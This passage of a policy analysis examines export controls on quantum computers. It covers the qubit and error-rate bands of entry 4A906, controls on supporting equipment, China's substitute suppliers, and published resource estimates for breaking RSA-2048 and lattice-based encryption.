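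The case of quantum computers also fits the political explanation, since several governments settled on similar wording soon after they stopped waiting for consensus. If the lack of a yardstick had been the main obstacle, they would probably have argued for longer. But their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because governments that adopt the same number benefit from the American licence exception, whether or not their own experts think the number is right. Governments that doubted the threshold also had little reason to contest it in Vienna while Russia was blocking new entries.

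The omission of the satellite image software is harder to blame on Russia alone. Russia could keep it off the Wassenaar list but not out of the EU's 500-series, yet it does not appear in the University of Liège's summary of the 2025 additions. The EU may have found the American description too narrow to be useful, or may not have shared the concern. General-purpose AI models are also missing from the summary, although the Commission had put artificial intelligence among its four most urgent fields.

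Political conflict therefore explains most of the deadlock in Wassenaar, while the missing yardstick matters more for the quality of the entries that governments adopted elsewhere. If Russia lifted its veto, the members could add quantum computers at their next plenary, but they would probably use the threshold already in national law. They would have to look at what the machines can do to find out whether that threshold separates dangerous machines from harmless ones.

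## Quantum computers controlled by qubit number and error rate

Governments adopted a threshold for quantum computers in the form of a table of eight bands that combines the number of physical qubits with the C-NOT error. American officials proposed a control list entry for these machines in 2021, but according to Lawfare, trouble coordinating between agencies and fear of holding back domestic industry delayed it. In September 2024, the United States followed several of its partners by adopting entry 4A906. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Implements Controls on Quantum Computing and Other Advanced Technologies* (2024) refers to "broad technical agreement" among these countries.

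### The eight bands

To use the table, an exporter finds the row for the machine's number of physical qubits. The entry covers the machine if its C-NOT error is no higher than the limit in that row. The last column is the row's smallest qubit number multiplied by its error limit, which gives the average number of failures in a run with one operation per qubit.

| Physical qubits | Controlled if the C-NOT error is at most | Smallest qubit number × error limit |
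|---|---|---|
| 34–99 | 0.0001 | 0.0034 |
| 100–199 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 200–349 | 0.002 | 0.4 |
| 350–499 | 0.003 | 1.05 |
| 500–699 | 0.004 | 2.0 |
| 700–1,099 | 0.005 | 3.5 |
| 1,100–1,999 | 0.006 | 6.6 |
| 2,000 or more | Any error rate | – |

A qubit counts only if it is "fully controlled", "connected" and "working". The Bureau of Industry and Security defines a fully controlled qubit as one the operator can calibrate, set to a starting state, perform operations on and read out. Qubits are connected if the machine can carry out a two-qubit operation between any pair of them, though not necessarily directly. On many chips a qubit can interact only with its neighbours, so the machine has to pass information from one qubit to the next. A working qubit can take part in any quantum computation with the accuracy given in the system's specifications.

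The manufacturer writes those specifications, so it has some influence over the count. For example, the entry would not cover a machine with 1,150 qubits and an average error of 0.0065, which is slightly too high. If the manufacturer tightens its specifications and stops using the worst 100 qubits, the remaining 1,050 might have an average error of 0.0048, and the machine would need a licence. Requiring one is reasonable, because the machine may well be a better computer without those qubits, but its hardware has not changed.

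The entry defines the error rate as an average over neighbouring pairs of qubits, but does not specify whether to test the pairs one at a time or all at once, when operations can disturb each other. A 150-qubit machine with an error rate of 0.0009 when pairs are tested one at a time and 0.0012 when they are tested together would be controlled under the first test but not the second.

The entry covers computers that work through a sequence of operations or measurements, but not quantum annealers, which handle only certain optimisation problems. It also covers qubit chips and control equipment specially designed for a controlled machine, including links that carry quantum states between chips. These links could otherwise have become a loophole like the clusters of the 1990s, because they can join two 50-qubit computers into one 100-qubit machine, which an ordinary network cannot do.

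Customers abroad can also use a quantum computer over the internet without importing it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to this kind of use.

### Real machines

The table below applies the bands to machines of different sizes. The first is a 24-qubit Chinese computer that Howell (2023) mentions in *To Restrict, or Not to Restrict, That Is the Quantum Question*. The error rates for Helios and Willow are the manufacturers' own figures.

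| Machine | Physical qubits | Two-qubit error | Limit for its size | Controlled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese computer, as of 2023 | 24 | – | None | No, too few qubits |
| Origin Quantum's computer | 72 | – | 0.0001 | Almost certainly not |
| Quantinuum's Helios (2025) | 98 | About 0.0008 | 0.0001 | No |
| Google's Willow (2024) | 105 | About 0.0033 | 0.001 | No |
| IBM's Condor (2023) | 1,121 | – | 0.006 | Only if its error is 0.006 or less |
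| D-Wave's annealers | Several thousand | – | None | No, annealers are exempt |

Helios, a trapped-ion computer, has an error rate about eight times the maximum at which computers in its qubit band need a licence. With two more qubits of the same quality, it would have been in the next band, where the maximum is 0.001, and would have needed a licence. Willow has more qubits, but its error rate is three times the maximum for its band. Origin Quantum's computer uses superconducting circuits, as Willow does, and would need an error rate 33 times lower than Willow's to fall under the entry.

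Manufacturers often publish the error rate of a two-qubit operation other than the C-NOT. Google's figure for Willow is for an operation that becomes a C-NOT when two single-qubit steps are added, each of which can also fail. The correction is small and doesn't change Willow's classification, but it could change the classification of a machine right at the limit.

### The logic of the table

The bands can exempt a more useful machine while controlling a less useful one, and Helios is a real example. A 99-qubit machine with an error of 0.0005 needs no licence, while a 100-qubit machine with an error of 0.0009 does. If operations fail independently, the first machine completes 1,000 operations without an error about 61% of the time, and the second about 41%. Most buyers would prefer the first, since one extra qubit rarely makes up for almost twice as many errors.

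Any threshold will separate some machines that are nearly alike, but the step at 100 qubits is especially large because the error limit rises tenfold there. The limit doubles at 200 qubits and rises by at most half at each later step.

The error-rate limits also rise with the number of qubits, even though a larger machine needs more accurate operations to get all its qubits through a computation without a failure. If officials had set the limits to control every machine that could do so equally well, the last column of the first table would be constant, but it rises from 0.0034 to 6.6. A run with one operation per qubit succeeds more than 99% of the time at the limit for 34 qubits, but only about once in 750 attempts at the limit for 1,100 qubits.

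The Bureau of Industry and Security said the error limits rise with the number of qubits because of error correction. A machine with many qubits can use most of them to check the others, so it can tolerate more errors. According to the bureau, the tolerable error rate levels off at about 0.01 for machines with around 2,000 qubits.

A rough calculation supports this explanation. In the surface code, a widely studied method of error correction, one logical qubit of size *d* takes 2*d*² − 1 physical qubits, where *d* is an odd number. If the physical error rate *p* is below about 0.01, the logical qubit's error rate per round of checks is approximately:

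0.1 × (*p* / 0.01)^((*d* + 1)/2)

A machine with 100 physical qubits can support *d* = 7, which takes 97 of them. At the error-rate limit of 0.001, the logical error is 0.1 × 0.1⁴, or 0.00001. The same calculation for the 34-qubit band gives the same result. With 1,100 qubits, *d* can be 23, and at the limit of 0.006 the logical error is 0.1 × 0.6¹², or about 0.0002. From the lowest limit to the highest, the logical error grows about 20-fold, while the product in the first table grows about 1,900-fold.

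The bands therefore seem closer to testing whether a machine could make one fairly good logical qubit than to testing what it can compute without error correction. This doesn't prove that officials used such a formula, because other tables that rise towards 0.01 would give similar results. One logical qubit is a long way from a useful computer, so the table measures engineering progress rather than the capability of concern. The top band doesn't fit even this interpretation. It covers a machine with 2,000 qubits and an error of 0.03 as long as its qubits count as working, although the bureau's own account implies that such a machine is too unreliable for error correction.

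The bands omit two other properties that matter to users, one of which is speed. *Export Controls as Innovation Marketing?* (Nguyen, 2025) describes a trade-off in which qubits tend to be either long-lived but slow or fast but short-lived. A machine that needs a month for a calculation can have the same classification as one that needs an hour.

The other is how directly the qubits are connected. If they sit in a row and can interact only with their neighbours, an operation between two qubits ten places apart takes nine swaps of three C-NOTs each plus the operation itself, or 28 operations in all. At an error rate of 0.001 per operation, the whole sequence succeeds 97.2% of the time. A machine that can bring any two qubits together needs only one operation, which succeeds 99.9% of the time. The difference is large over a long computation, but both machines fall into the same band.

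### The missing explanation

For several months, governments gave no technical reasons for the figures. Slashdot's *Multiple Nations Enact Mysterious Export Controls On Quantum Computers* (2024) relays an investigation by New Scientist, which asked dozens of countries for the scientific basis and was told it was secret for national security reasons. PC Gamer's *Multiple governments around the world have secretly agreed to restrict the export* reports that the British government turned down New Scientist's request. According to Nguyen, the Dutch trade minister justified the controls by saying that quantum computers contribute to "certain advanced military applications", but that does not explain why a band begins at 350 qubits rather than 300.

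Christopher Monroe, a co-founder of the quantum computing company IonQ, said he had no idea who had worked out the numbers. He guessed that they might reflect the point at which an ordinary computer can no longer simulate a quantum one. He considered this a poor reason for a control, because a quantum computer can be impossible to simulate and still have no practical use.

His guess is plausible for the lowest number but not for the whole table. Storing the 17 billion weights that describe 34 qubits takes about 275 gigabytes at 16 bytes each, which a large server can hold. Each additional qubit doubles the memory needed. The largest supercomputers can hold the roughly 280 terabytes needed for 44 qubits, but not the roughly 18 million terabytes needed for 60. Exact simulation becomes infeasible long before 100 qubits, so it can't explain the bands above that number.

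The American rule of September 2024 finally gave a partial explanation. Besides the argument about error correction, the Bureau of Industry and Security stated that 34 qubits at the specified error rate represent "a high level of technological sophistication". It said that the qubit number measures engineering progress and the error rate measures quality, and argued that the two together are more informative than either alone. Nguyen objects that the bureau cited no studies and named no scientific experts it had consulted.

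Some of the secrecy may be justified, since a full explanation could reveal which uses intelligence agencies fear most. But it prevents outside engineers from finding mistakes. Critics could rework the supercomputer thresholds of Goodman and colleagues, but nobody outside government can rework the quantum table, because the assumptions behind its bands are not public.

### Refrigerators, electronics and silicon

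The same American rule covers equipment and materials for building quantum computers. Superconducting processors need dilution refrigerators, which use a mixture of two kinds of helium to cool to 0.02 degrees above absolute zero (0.02 K) or less. According to EMSNow's *BIS Imposes New Export Controls on Quantum, Semiconductor and Additive Manufacturing Technologies*, the rule covers systems that can remove at least 600 microwatts of heat at 0.1 K or below for more than 48 hours, and certain pre-coolers that reach below 4 K.

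The Bureau of Industry and Security based the limit for complete refrigerators on the systems on the market. Laboratories tend to use the least powerful ones for basic research and the most powerful ones for larger quantum computers, though the bureau concedes that the distinction is "not clear-cut". A physicist who studies unusual materials may therefore need a licence for a refrigerator that won't be used to cool qubits.

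Electronics are a bottleneck for larger machines. Ordinary control chips don't work at such low temperatures and would heat the qubits, so engineers place them at a distance and connect them by cables. As the number of qubits grows, the cables take up too much room and slow the machine down. One possible solution is chips designed to work at 4.5 K or below, which the rule controls. It also controls the sensitive amplifiers used to read the qubits' faint signals. A further entry covers equipment for testing qubit chips in the cold while they are still on a wafer at least 100 millimetres across. This equipment speeds up development by letting engineers collect data on many devices quickly.

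Some quantum computers use the spin of single electrons in silicon or germanium. Certain isotopes of these elements have a magnetic nucleus that disturbs the electrons, so manufacturers remove those isotopes. The rule covers silicon with less than 0.08% of isotopes other than silicon-28 and silicon-30. Natural silicon has about 4.7%, almost 60 times the limit. Sellers already supply a certificate stating the isotopic composition, which a customs officer can compare with the limit.

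These items are all easier to specify than a useful quantum computer, but the security value of controlling them still depends on which kind of computer succeeds. Helios, the trapped-ion machine that was closest to its next band in the comparison above, does not need a dilution refrigerator. If trapped ions turn out to be the best approach, the refrigerator control will have delayed China's work on a less successful approach.

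### The dispute over timing

Howell, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in May 2023 that it was too early for export controls on quantum technology. Few scalable systems existed, benchmarks for judging them were still developing, and companies were pursuing at least 12 kinds of hardware that shared few critical parts. Controls could also weaken start-ups that had little revenue and cut American scientists off from ideas and people abroad, since China and the United States were each other's most frequent research partners in the field.

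Howell considered controls on particular buyers unsatisfactory too, because they do not automatically cover a listed company's subsidiaries. The Chinese facial recognition company SenseTime reportedly bought restricted American chips through its subsidiaries in early 2023. As first steps, Howell recommended screening American investment in China, mapping the supply chain, and developing ways to tell when export controls had become worthwhile, which might be when the United States had a clear lead.

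By September 2024 the governments had dealt with one of these objections. Howell feared that foreign companies would supply whatever American ones could not, and the coordinated controls made that harder. But coordination did not produce better benchmarks or show which hardware would win, and MERICS still saw no frontrunner that December. The control on computers may have imposed little immediate burden, because it covered few existing machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected about 800 additional submissions under the whole rule, which also covered chip-making tools and metal 3D printers.

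Nguyen goes further and argues that imagined futures, rather than existing machines, drive the controls. One imagined machine is a universal computer that would transform every industry, and governments want to control it for the sake of sovereignty. Another would break the encryption that protects the internet. A third would correct its own errors, and the first country to build it would have a triumph like the Soviet launch of Sputnik. In this view, the controls are partly "innovation marketing" that lets a state show it has quantum technology worth protecting. In the meantime, governments can regulate only the network of laboratories, equipment and people involved in trying to build the machines.

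Nguyen's main evidence is that governments set a threshold of 2,000 qubits when the largest processor had 1,121. But the table of thresholds begins at 34 qubits, and a machine launched the year after the American rule was two qubits short of needing a licence. The lower bands are therefore closer to what engineers have built than the top one is.

Nguyen also finds it odd that the new entries left out quantum sensors, which are more mature and have clearer military uses, but allows that older entries on lasers and sensors may already cover them. This seems to explain the omission at least partly, because Howell reported in 2023 that sensing was the only general category of quantum technology under American export controls. Imagined futures explain the limits on computers better than the limit on refrigerators, which the bureau took from products already on the market.

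The case for acting early depends mainly on who controls the supply chain now. Cho and Shagina, in an analysis summarised by The Quantum Insider, argue that a few companies in allied countries make several parts that are hard to replace, including dilution refrigerators, enriched silicon and control electronics. If governments wait until quantum computers have proved useful, rivals may have built their own suppliers, and "anticipatory containment" would come too late.

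The Regulatory Review's *Quantum Technology and Export Controls* discusses Svetlicinii and Su's argument that the young industry is harder to control because it lacks established supply chains and choke points. The refrigerator is a choke point for superconducting computers but not for the whole industry, because other approaches don't need it. Governments have partly hedged against this by controlling inputs for several approaches, but each added control also affects research unrelated to the feared uses.

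### Chinese replacements

Foreign suppliers' advantage may already be shrinking. In *Export Controls Accelerate China's Quantum Supply Chain* (2025), a guest commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Huber argues that the controls slowed Chinese quantum research for a time but also helped Chinese suppliers. Before the controls, these suppliers struggled to persuade laboratories to choose an unproven local product over an established foreign one. Once foreign equipment became hard to get, the laboratories had to buy locally and had good reason to help the suppliers improve.

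Huber adds that local companies can send someone to repair a machine, whereas a foreign machine might have to go back to Europe or the United States. By April 2025, technicians in the Chinese city of Hefei were assembling dilution refrigerators in a company workshop. According to The Quantum Insider, QuantumCTek and a research centre in Anhui province co-founded by Origin Quantum began factory production of them. China also exports some equipment. Huber says the Chinese company Precilaser has sold Harvard University nearly 100 sets of laser equipment used in quantum experiments.

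It is harder to say how much of this the controls caused. Huber traces the foundations of the Chinese supply chain to years of government support and to early signs of American controls in 2018, when the Commerce Department put quantum technology on its first list of categories for review. The long delay before the rule gave Chinese companies time to prepare. Some of the new factories would probably have opened without the controls. The Precilaser sales show that a Chinese supplier can compete, but not that the controls caused its success.

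Neither account compares Chinese refrigerators with Western ones in cooling power, reliability or price. Officials would need those figures to judge foreign availability. The control would have almost no purpose if a Chinese factory made hundreds of good refrigerators a year, but a few weak ones would be little reason to drop it.

The answer also varies by item. Russia and China can produce some silicon-28 themselves. Many countries make lasers and optical parts, and Cho and Shagina expect controls on these to raise costs and cause delays without stopping a determined buyer. They conclude that governments also have to keep their own critical suppliers in business, which is difficult if controls take away customers. In May 2026 the US government proposed investing $2 billion in nine quantum companies.

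### Executive Order 14413

On 22 June 2026 President Trump signed *Ushering in the Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation*, an order that addresses part of the measurement problem. It instructs the Secretary of Energy to establish a national centre that will develop the tools "required to accurately assess the performance of quantum computing systems". The deadline is 19 December 2026, more than two years after the government began to require licences based on performance.

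The order also calls for agencies to have a way to share what they know about commercial machines. It directs intelligence and defence officials to assess what the growing size and performance of these machines mean for national security, including for the switch to new forms of encryption. They must report within a year and annually after that. Officials could use this work to revise entry 4A906, replacing the present bands with limits tied to a use that worries them, but the order does not direct them to do so and does not mention the qubit and error thresholds.

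On export controls, the White House order says that security measures should protect critical information "while not unduly impacting quantum innovation in the United States", and that the State and Commerce Departments should coordinate their policies with allies to keep important quantum technologies from countries of concern. The order also promotes the industry that the controls affect by setting up an effort to build a quantum computer large enough for scientific discovery. It gives the Secretary of Energy 90 days to identify the technical specifications the computer would need.

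Those specifications are derived by starting from a scientific task and working out what machine could perform it, which is how Goodman and colleagues found the upper bound for supercomputers. Officials could do the same for a military task. The best-studied one is breaking encryption, for which researchers have published estimates of the number of qubits, the error rate and the running time.

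## Estimating how far away a code-breaking quantum computer is

The published estimates describe a computer that nobody has built. To judge how far away it is, an official must also compare today's machines with it, but quantum engineers have no common scale for doing so.

### Rival machines and partial measures

The variety of hardware is one obstacle to making an estimate. *Quantum Computing* (2026) compares six kinds. Superconducting circuits work quickly but lose their quantum state sooner than most rivals. Trapped ions keep theirs for seconds, and any ion can interact with any other, but each operation is slow. Researchers have held more than 6,000 neutral atoms in a single array, though error rates are still significant. Photons work at room temperature, but it is hard to make them interact. The other two kinds are electron spins in silicon and topological qubits, and nobody has conclusively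 shown that topological qubits work.

Superconducting circuits will do better on a measure that rewards speed, and ions on one that rewards accuracy. Lall, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *A Review and Collection of Metrics and Benchmarks for Quantum Computers*, warn that a standard set of benchmarks could affect which companies succeed commercially, so it must not give any type of hardware an unfair advantage. Their review sorts existing measures into ten groups. The table shows how much some common measures cover.

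| Measure | Size | Quality | Speed | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of usable qubits | Yes | No | No | No |
| Average error of a two-qubit operation | No | Yes | No | No |
| Time per operation | No | No | Yes | No |
| Quantum volume | Up to a point | Yes | No | No |
| Accuracy on a standard task, such as a chemistry problem | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |

Quantum volume, which IBM researchers developed, combines size and quality in one number. A tester chooses a number of qubits, *n*, and runs random programs with *n* layers of operations. In each layer, the machine pairs the qubits off at random and applies a random operation to each pair. An ordinary computer works out which results should be more likely than the median result. A perfect machine would produce one of these results about 85% of the time, and a machine that outputs pure noise would do so 50% of the time. The machine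 being tested passes if it does so more than two-thirds of the time. Its quantum volume is 2ⁿ for the largest *n* at which it passes.

Suppose a 100-qubit machine can bring any two qubits together and has a C-NOT error rate of 0.002. A random operation on a pair takes three C-NOTs, so a program with 15 qubits and 15 layers of seven pairs uses 315 of them. The chance that none has an error is 0.998³¹⁵, or about 53%. An error-free run produces a likely result about 85% of the time. If any error turns the output into noise, the other runs do so 50% of the time. The machine therefore produces a likely result 0.53 × 85% + 0.47 × 50% = 69% of the time, which is above the two-thirds needed to pass. With 16 qubits and 16 layers, the program needs 384 C-NOTs, the figure drops to 66%, and the machine fails. Its quantum volume is therefore 2¹⁵, or 32,768.

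The machine would get the same score if it had only 15 qubits, or if every operation took a thousand times longer. Halving the error rate would let it pass with about 22 qubits and multiply the score by 128, which exaggerates a useful improvement. The test also requires an ordinary computer to predict the results, which is infeasible for 60 qubits, let alone the 1,400 or so that a code-breaking machine would need.

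Even a simple measure can mislead. Lall and colleagues point out that manufacturers use different versions of the same measure and often disclose too little for anyone to reproduce their figures. They add that the average error rates from common tests do not correspond directly to the quantity that determines whether error correction works. For example, a machine that always turns its qubits slightly too far can accumulate errors faster than one with the same average error rate but random faults. The export thresholds for quantum computers use this kind of average.

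The review recommends that standards bodies agree on the mature measures and on what data a company should publish with each result, but that they wait to standardise methods that are still changing. This would make claims easier to compare, but an official would still have no rule for combining the scores into an estimate of how far away a code-breaking machine is.

### From an algorithm to a number of qubits

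Resource estimation starts from a task and calculates what machine could perform it, so it does not need a general score. The usual task is breaking RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption that relies on the difficulty of factoring. Anyone can look up the 2,048-bit number *N*, but reading the messages requires the two prime numbers whose product is *N*.

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm for finding the prime factors of a number *N*. It divides the powers of a chosen number by *N* and looks for a repeating pattern in the remainders. For example, if *N* is 15, the powers of 2 (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and so on) leave remainders of 2, 4, 8, 1, 2 and so on, which repeat every four steps. Raising 2 to half that length gives 2² = 4, and the numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the prime factors of 15. For a 2,048-bit number, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary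 computer to find. A quantum computer can work on all the powers in superposition and use interference to find the pattern's length.

In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, Google researcher Gidney (2025) estimates the hardware needed to run a modern version of this algorithm. The first step is to count what the algorithm would need on an error-free quantum computer, which is about 1,400 logical qubits, including 1,280 that hold the input, and 6.5 billion Toffoli gates. A Toffoli gate flips one qubit if two others are both in state 1. Estimates usually count these gates because they are among the operations that need the most resources under error correction.

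The next step is to decide how reliable the logical qubits must be. One run takes about 12 hours and uses up to 1,600 logical qubits, including workspace. The machine checks each one for errors every microsecond, which makes about 7 × 10¹³ chances for a logical qubit to fail during the run. If each logical qubit has a one in 10¹⁵ chance of failing per check, a whole run succeeds about 93% of the time.

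Gidney then estimates how many physical qubits it takes to achieve that rate, assuming a square grid of qubits that interact only with their neighbours and fail once in 1,000 operations. A logical qubit in active use needs 1,352 physical qubits. An idle logical qubit needs only 430, because a second layer of error checks allows denser storage.

| Part of the computer | Logical qubits | Physical qubits for each | Physical qubits in total |
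|---|---|---|---|
| Input, in dense storage | 1,280 | 430 | 550,400 |
| Other numbers in active use | 131 | 1,352 | 177,112 |
| Workspace | 126 | 1,352 | 170,352 |
| Whole machine | 1,537 | – | 897,864 |

The run time depends mainly on how fast the machine can prepare the quantum states that Toffoli gates consume. Six areas of the workspace together produce one every 25 microseconds. At this rate, an addition or a table lookup takes about two milliseconds, and a full run takes 12 hours. The algorithm needs about nine successful runs, so the total is close to five days. Gidney rounds the results up to a million qubits and a week to leave room for inefficiencies.

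The estimate depends heavily on the assumed error rate and speed of the hardware. The error rate of Google's Willow chip is more than three times what Gidney assumes. At Willow's error rate, each logical qubit would need about four times as many physical qubits, according to the rough surface-code formula that seems to fit the export bands. If each round of checks took a millisecond instead of a microsecond, and everything else slowed down in proportion, the running time would increase from five days to almost 14 years.

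### From 20 million qubits to under one million

In 2019 Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. The 2025 estimate assumes the same grid, error rate and speed, but needs less than a twentieth as many qubits. The attack takes longer, but that offers little protection, since a spy agency could wait a week for an important key.

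Three changes account for most of the reduction. In 2024 Clémence Chevignard, Pierre-Alain Fouque and André Schrottenloher found a way to do the arithmetic approximately, in small pieces. This cut the number of logical qubits from about 3 to little more than 0.5 per bit of *N*. Their method needed two trillion Toffoli gates instead of three billion, but Gidney reduced that number by a factor of more than 100. The other two changes were storing idle qubits more densely and preparing the states for Toffoli gates more compactly.

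Suppose a company had announced plans in early 2024 for a machine with a million qubits and an error rate of 0.001. By the best estimate for such hardware, which dated from 2019, the machine would have been 20 times too small to break RSA-2048. Under a new estimate in May 2025, the same design would have been large enough, and an export threshold based on the 2019 estimate would have become 20 times too high. Thresholds for supercomputers went out of date mainly because the market raised the lower bound on what governments could control. For quantum computers, mathematicians can also lower the upper bound, a change that inspecting the hardware would not reveal.

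Researchers have since made further progress, some of it with the help of AI. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis*, used a language model to guide a search for better circuits and reduced the number of Toffoli gates to less than a sixth of Gidney's, though with more logical qubits. Sharma and Lau (2026), in *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, used a team of AI agents to help develop 42 circuits. The algorithm works with thousands of small primes, and for each one it consults a table at the same position. One of the main savings in these circuits comes from finding that position once and reading the entries for several primes together.

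One of their circuits would break RSA-2048 in 2.66 days on just under a million physical qubits, compared with 3.10 days for Gidney's circuit when they time it the same way. Another would take 16.2 hours with 3.18 million qubits. The circuit with the fewest Toffoli gates is not the fastest, because it spends longer looking things up in larger tables, so a reported drop in gate count doesn't always mean a quicker attack.

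Gidney wrote in 2025 that he saw no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten without changing the assumptions about the hardware. The newest results for the same hardware are consistent with this, since they mostly save time rather than qubits. But researchers had assumed for decades that factoring an *n*-bit number needed at least *n* logical qubits, until the 2024 method needed fewer.

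### Smaller machines on other assumptions

Other estimates from 2026 are far lower because they assume different machines.

| Year | Assumed hardware | Physical qubits | Time to break RSA-2048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Square grid, error rate of 0.001 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| 2025 | Same | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| 2026 | Same | 997,192 | 2.66 days |
| 2026 | Same | 3.18 million | 16.2 hours |
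| 2026 | Superconducting qubits with ten connections each | Under 100,000 | Nearly a month |
| 2026 | Cat qubits | 22,593 | 3.14 days |

The design with ten connections per qubit is called Pinnacle. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) cautions that Pinnacle's wiring cannot lie flat on a chip, and that nobody has simulated its error-correcting codes extensively or found efficient ways to decode them. The paper therefore traces progress over the years by comparing only estimates with similar hardware assumptions.

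Cat qubits are superconducting circuits that suppress bit flips, one of the two main kinds of error, in which a 0 turns into a 1 or the reverse. The machine can then devote most of its error correction to the other kind. In *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026) planned such a machine down to the layout of the chip. Their low estimate of the number of qubits needed depends on a qubit going about 100 years without a bit flip, far longer than anyone has measured. If the interval were about an hour, the machine would need some 45,000 qubits. Most of the team works for Alice & Bob, a company that makes cat qubits, so the team has an interest in the approach looking good. However, it states these conditions openly, and others can check the calculation.

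Neutral-atom designs show that a qubit count means little without the machine's speed. When Sharma and Lau applied their circuits to two compact neutral-atom designs, the best running times were 29 and 92 years. A third design, which does more of the work in parallel, would take 97 days. An intelligence agency might find the third design useful but would have little use for the other two.

The estimate also depends on which encryption the computer has to break. Many websites, messaging services and cryptocurrencies use elliptic-curve encryption, which has shorter keys than RSA. Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that about 30,000 cat qubits could break a common 256-bit curve in an hour, much less time than their machine would take to break RSA-2048. The first useful code-breaking computer may therefore break elliptic curves without ever breaking RSA-2048.

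The upper bound for a control threshold therefore depends on the kind of hardware and the kind of encryption. The top band of the export controls covers any machine with at least 2,000 physical qubits. The machine in Gidney's estimate has about 500 times that many, but the cat-qubit machine has only 11 times as many. A table of limits for each design would be more accurate, but it would be long, and officials would have to revise it whenever someone published a better circuit.

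Pappalardo and colleagues propose a test that could at least show progress towards an attack on RSA-2048. The machine would solve a related problem with a 512-bit number, which ordinary computers can already do. They estimate that this would take 6,656 cat qubits and 21 minutes. The test uses all the building blocks of the RSA-2048 attack, whereas factoring very small numbers makes some of them unnecessary. Anyone could check the answer. Passing would show that a machine had the necessary size, quality and speed together, but today's machines are too small for the test.

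### A quantum attack on lattice problems

Mathematical advances can also affect the encryption meant to replace RSA. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has approved several post-quantum methods, which should withstand quantum computers. Two of the most important are ML-KEM, for agreeing on secret keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures. Both rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given position is very hard for an attacker, who has a much less convenient description of the grid than the key's owner.

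NIST's methods use structured lattices, whose repeating patterns make them more efficient. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the best practical attacks ignore this structure and treat the lattices like any others. On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits the structure. According to Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, the company found the algorithm using unreleased Claude models.

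The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, so the number of steps it needs grows much more slowly with the size of the lattice than cryptographers had expected. For certain structured lattices of size *n*, that number grows roughly like *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*, or equivalently 2 to the power of a multiple of (log₂ *n*)². When a designer doubles *n* from 256 to 512, (log₂ *n*)² rises from 64 to 81, so the exponent grows by only 27%, whereas it would double for an attack that takes 2 to the power of a multiple of *n* steps. Making the lattice larger therefore adds much less protection against this algorithm than against an exponential-time attack.

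This describes how the number of operations grows with *n*, but that number can still be enormous even when *n* is small. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers to whom Anthropic showed the results two weeks before publication, found that the algorithm does not break the NIST standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that attacking even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, under assumptions that favour the attacker. By comparison, Gidney's attack on RSA-2048 takes about 2³³ Toffoli gates. The new attack also needs vastly more computation than the best older attacks on the same standards. ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach higher security levels by combining more components of size 256 rather than by increasing *n*, so the slow growth with *n* does not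 directly apply to them.

The panel expects others to improve the attack soon, but does not know whether the improvements will make the actual standards easier to break. The history of factoring is some reason for caution, since the arithmetic behind Gidney's estimate looked impractical in 2024 because it needed two trillion Toffoli gates. However, Gidney had to reduce the gate count by a factor of a few hundred, whereas the computation needed for the lattice attack would have to shrink by a factor with hundreds of digits. Anthropic's other findings support the security of unstructured lattices, which are less efficient but have fewer patterns for an attacker to exploit.

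The panel recommends continuing the move to post-quantum encryption, because a far smaller quantum computer would be enough to break the older methods. It also advises combining methods that rest on different mathematics and designing systems so that engineers can replace a method quickly. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards and urged organisations to speed up the move.

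The day before, three US agencies issued a separate warning about encryption already in use. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some current systems, but saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. It did not say which methods the discoveries affect.

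Specialists have had to guess from the wording of the NSA's advice. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) quotes the security engineer Filippo Valsorda as concluding that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people believed. Hurst is less sure, because earlier NSA guidance already preferred larger curves and longer RSA keys. If someone has found a weakness that ordinary computers can exploit, the size of the best quantum computer would be a poor guide to how long that encryption will last.

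### DARPA's Quantum Benchmarking Initiative

The US defence research agency DARPA reviews companies' plans for future machines instead of seeking a single score for existing ones. It started the Quantum Benchmarking Initiative in 2024 to find out whether any company could, by 2033, build a quantum computer whose results are worth more than it costs.

The review has three stages. In stage A, which lasts six months, a company describes the computer it wants to build and explains why the design should work. Stage B takes a year and covers the research plan, including the main risks and the prototypes that would reduce them. In stage C, independent specialists check, partly by testing hardware, whether the company can build the machine as designed and whether it would work as intended. A company with an excellent processor could still fail if, for example, it had no credible way to connect a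 thousand such processors.

In November 2025 DARPA moved a first group of companies to stage B, including IBM, which uses superconducting circuits, and Quantinuum, which uses trapped ions. Microsoft and PsiQuantum had already entered the last phase of an earlier DARPA programme with similar goals. The companies use several kinds of hardware, so the reviewers have not yet settled on one approach.

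This is probably a better guide to engineering readiness than any single score, because specialists can examine how the parts of a plan fit together. It resembles an independent assessment on the technology readiness scale, but with a fixed goal and date. Other agencies will also benefit, because Executive Order 14413 requires agencies to share supply chain information, including data from DARPA's initiative (Ivezic 2026, *Trump Signs PQC Executive Order with Hard 2030 and 2031 Deadlines*).

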